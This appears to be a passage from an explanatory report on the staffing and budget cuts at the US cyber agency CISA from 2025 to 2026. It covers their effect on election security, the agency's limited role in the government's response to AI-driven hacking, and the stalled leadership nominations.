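Only the states story deals directly with the kind of help CISA provides, so this account of the agency's decline relies on other reporters. Axios' *One-third of top U.S. cyber force has left since Trump took office* reported around the start of June 2025 that roughly 1,000 people had left. About 174 had taken the first buyout offer and about 600 the second. The rest probably worked on contracts or in teams that the agency had cut. The White House had just proposed reducing CISA from 3,732 positions to 2,649 for the next fiscal year, but Axios' sources said the agency was already down to that size. Virtually all of its senior officials had left.

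During that autumn's government shutdown, the Department of Homeland Security laid off about 176 people, many or all of whom appeared to work at CISA, according to Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency*. The department had also moved many CISA workers to other agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

Officials have since given figures higher than a third. The Daily Herald quoted an internal memo from that November in which CISA's acting director described a vacancy rate of about 40 percent "across key mission areas". In June 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, called the agency "about half-staffed from what we need to be." These figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. The one-third figure is for people who left, the 40 percent is for empty posts in the areas the agency considers most important, and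 Mullin was comparing current staffing with what he thinks the job requires.

The size of CISA's budget cuts is unclear. *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* (Matishak, 2026) put them in the billions, but *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026), published nine days later, put them in the millions. The administration had proposed cuts of 17 percent for fiscal 2026 and as much as $707 million for the following year, so "billions" looks too high.

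By mid-2026 the administration was trying to hire again. Mullin promised to refill about 600 jobs, and by September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances, as Smalley (2026) reported in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*. But the budget proposal that included the $707 million cut would also have removed up to 766 full-time employees.

### The case for the cuts

The administration argues that CISA had drifted from its job. A Homeland Security spokesperson told Axios that under Biden the agency had focused on "censorship, branding and electioneering", and that the layoffs were part of getting it "back on mission". The complaint goes back to CISA's work against false claims about elections, which many Republicans thought singled out conservatives. Trump fired CISA's first director, Chris Krebs, after Krebs called the 2020 election the most secure in American history.

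At a hearing in July 2025, Senator Josh Hawley said officials had used phrases such as "information integrity" as euphemisms for censorship. Sean Plankey, then Trump's nominee to run CISA, promised Hawley that he would refocus the agency on critical infrastructure, according to *Hawley Secures Pledge from Trump Nominee* (2025), published by the senator's office. Plankey also told the committee that he wanted to restore CISA to the powers Congress had given it, Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Nominee Pushes Cyber Law Renewal, Ducks Election Questions* (2025).

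The argument that CISA could be smaller has some merit. The agency added more than 2,200 people between July 2021 and January 2025, so the cuts partly reversed recent growth. In Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency*, published a year into Trump's term, CISA's then acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, said the agency had supported more than 4,000 victims of cyber incidents in 2025 and triaged over 30,000 incidents. Without the same counts for earlier years, though, readers can't tell whether the smaller agency was doing more or less.

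A return to core work would explain why the administration closed the election and disinformation teams, but it does much less to explain the other losses. CISA cut contracts for threat hunting (searching networks for intruders who have already got in), and the October layoffs reached its Infrastructure Security division, even though protecting infrastructure is the mission the administration wanted CISA to return to. By promising to rehire, Mullin in effect admitted that the cuts had gone too far, even by the administration's own standard.

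### Less help for election officials

CISA put more than a dozen election staff on leave in early 2025, and in March the administration cut $10 million from two cybersecurity programmes, one of them for state and local election officials. Karnowski and Smyth (2025), in *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections*, asked several states about the November 2025 elections. California said it had received little if any help from CISA, which had told the state in September that it was leaving a joint task force that supported county election offices. Mississippi, a Republican-run state, confirmed that CISA had not been involved in its election. Pennsylvania was relying on CISA much less and had turned to its state police and local experts.

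Los Angeles County was still getting threat intelligence, network monitoring and security tests from CISA, but local governments now had to pay for some services that had been free. Orange County's registrar said state and county offices had stepped in to replace the lost support.

These accounts fit the story about states organising their own help, but they also show the limits of that help. States can hire someone else to test their equipment, but Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, told the reporters that they have no substitute for classified briefings on foreign threats. CISA said it remained ready to help if asked.

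In early 2026 the House approved a spending bill that told CISA to restart its election security programme. Matishak found that the agency had stayed largely out of public view before that November's midterms. A spokesperson said it had still offered free services such as vulnerability scanning and had activated a group to share threat information.

### Lost capacity and proven harm

The evidence that CISA can do less is strong because it comes from staff counts, an internal memo, states that lost services and the secretary in charge. There is much weaker evidence that the cuts allowed an attack to succeed or made one more damaging.

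Neither of the large breaches that Miller covered has been shown to result from the cuts to CISA. The SharePoint hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's own product. Blaming the cuts would require evidence that, for instance, an agency missed a warning or left a system unpatched because the people who used to help were gone. The court hack may have grown out of a 2020 breach, long before the cuts, and the courts are outside the executive branch that the administration was shrinking.

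In October 2025, Miller shared a post by an Axios reporter, who wrote that CISA's stakeholder engagement division, which deals with outside partners, had sent no updates for a week about an intrusion at F5, a company whose equipment manages network traffic. That would be a drop in service during a live incident. But the reporter could not tell whether the cause was the earlier cuts or the shutdown, when CISA had sent home about 35 percent of its workforce. The post also did not identify anyone who suffered an attack because of the missing updates.

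The outages of November 2026 came when CISA was visibly weak, but Andersen, its acting director, told Starks there was no sign of malicious activity behind the aviation ground stop. The episode shows the risk of guessing at the cause of an outage.

Some harm from a weaker CISA would be hard to see, because if fewer people search networks for intruders, more break-ins may go unnoticed and uncounted. The comparison with the past is also uncertain, since some experts doubted how well CISA protected critical infrastructure before the cuts. It is reasonable to say that the cuts raised the risk, but nobody has yet shown by how much.

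### CISA's place in the AI response

The staff losses mattered more once AI models could find and exploit software flaws. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reported in May 2026 that CISA had not been among the agencies with early access to Anthropic's Mythos. CISA had not replaced Einstein, its chief AI officer, since she resigned in February 2025. Andersen joined the White House's early calls with technology companies about the new models, but one source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game," and another said Andersen had little influence on what followed.

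Part of the trouble was Trump's view of the agency. A source familiar with his thinking told Axios that he associates CISA with Krebs's verdict on the 2020 election rather than with power plants or telephone networks. Michael Daniel, a White House cyber coordinator under Obama, gave a more practical reason. He said CISA no longer had enough experienced people to tell policymakers, as it normally would, how threats were changing and how industry was responding.

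Trump's June executive order still gave CISA a formal role and called for wider access to defensive tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which rarely have large security teams. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Andersen insisted CISA was ready to take a leading role in carrying out the order.

In October, Trump announced the task force, which he named the "Super Intelligence Force". Geller (2026) writes in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that its job includes coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure organisations. The group adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to do its work. It commissioned an outside report on subjects including cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

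At its November 12 meeting, the task force discussed how to get infrastructure companies to report AI-powered attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). This problem is close to CISA's usual work. A 2015 law on sharing threat information gave companies some protection, but it was due to expire in December, and Congress had already let it lapse once, the previous autumn.

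CISA's exclusion may be less complete than it looks. Geller documented its absence from public discussions of the task force, but its staff could be contributing in private. It was also still doing operational work, such as the guidance on AI attack software issued with foreign counterparts around the start of December. Over the year, though, policymakers tended to consult CISA late or not at all on AI policy, then expect it to help carry that policy out.

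### Who runs the agency

CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. Plankey's nomination stalled, Trump renominated him in January 2026, and he withdrew in April. Gottumukkala ran the agency until February, amid reports that he had failed a polygraph and tried to force out its chief information officer. Andersen then took over, and John Zangardi, a former Homeland Security official, told Starks that morale had recovered under him. But Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that a confirmed director has more weight when agencies compete for the White House's attention.

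On November 9, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data company Palantir, to direct CISA. At his hearing ten days later, LoSapio compared CISA to the 911 emergency line and promised senators an analysis of the gaps left by the cuts, Matishak reported. He would not say that the agency needed more money, but said he would request it if the analysis showed a need. Geller (2026), in *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*, found that his answers about how he would restore the agency were high-level and short on information.

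He ran into more immediate trouble when he declined to say who won the 2020 election and denied that there had been an attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to place holds on the nomination, according to DiMolfetta's *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (2026). A hold is a senator's notice that they will object to a quick vote. It does not defeat a nomination, but it forces Senate leaders to spend time on it, and they had little to spare before the end of the year.

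The nomination at least helps Andersen stay. Montgomery had said that choosing a nominee would pause the 210-day limit on Andersen's time as acting director. If the Senate adjourns without a vote, Trump would have to nominate LoSapio again, as he did with Plankey. Democrats take control of the Senate in January, and Maggie Hassan will become chair of the committee that questioned LoSapio. She was one of the two senators who wrote to the White House about the Chinese AI hacking campaign.
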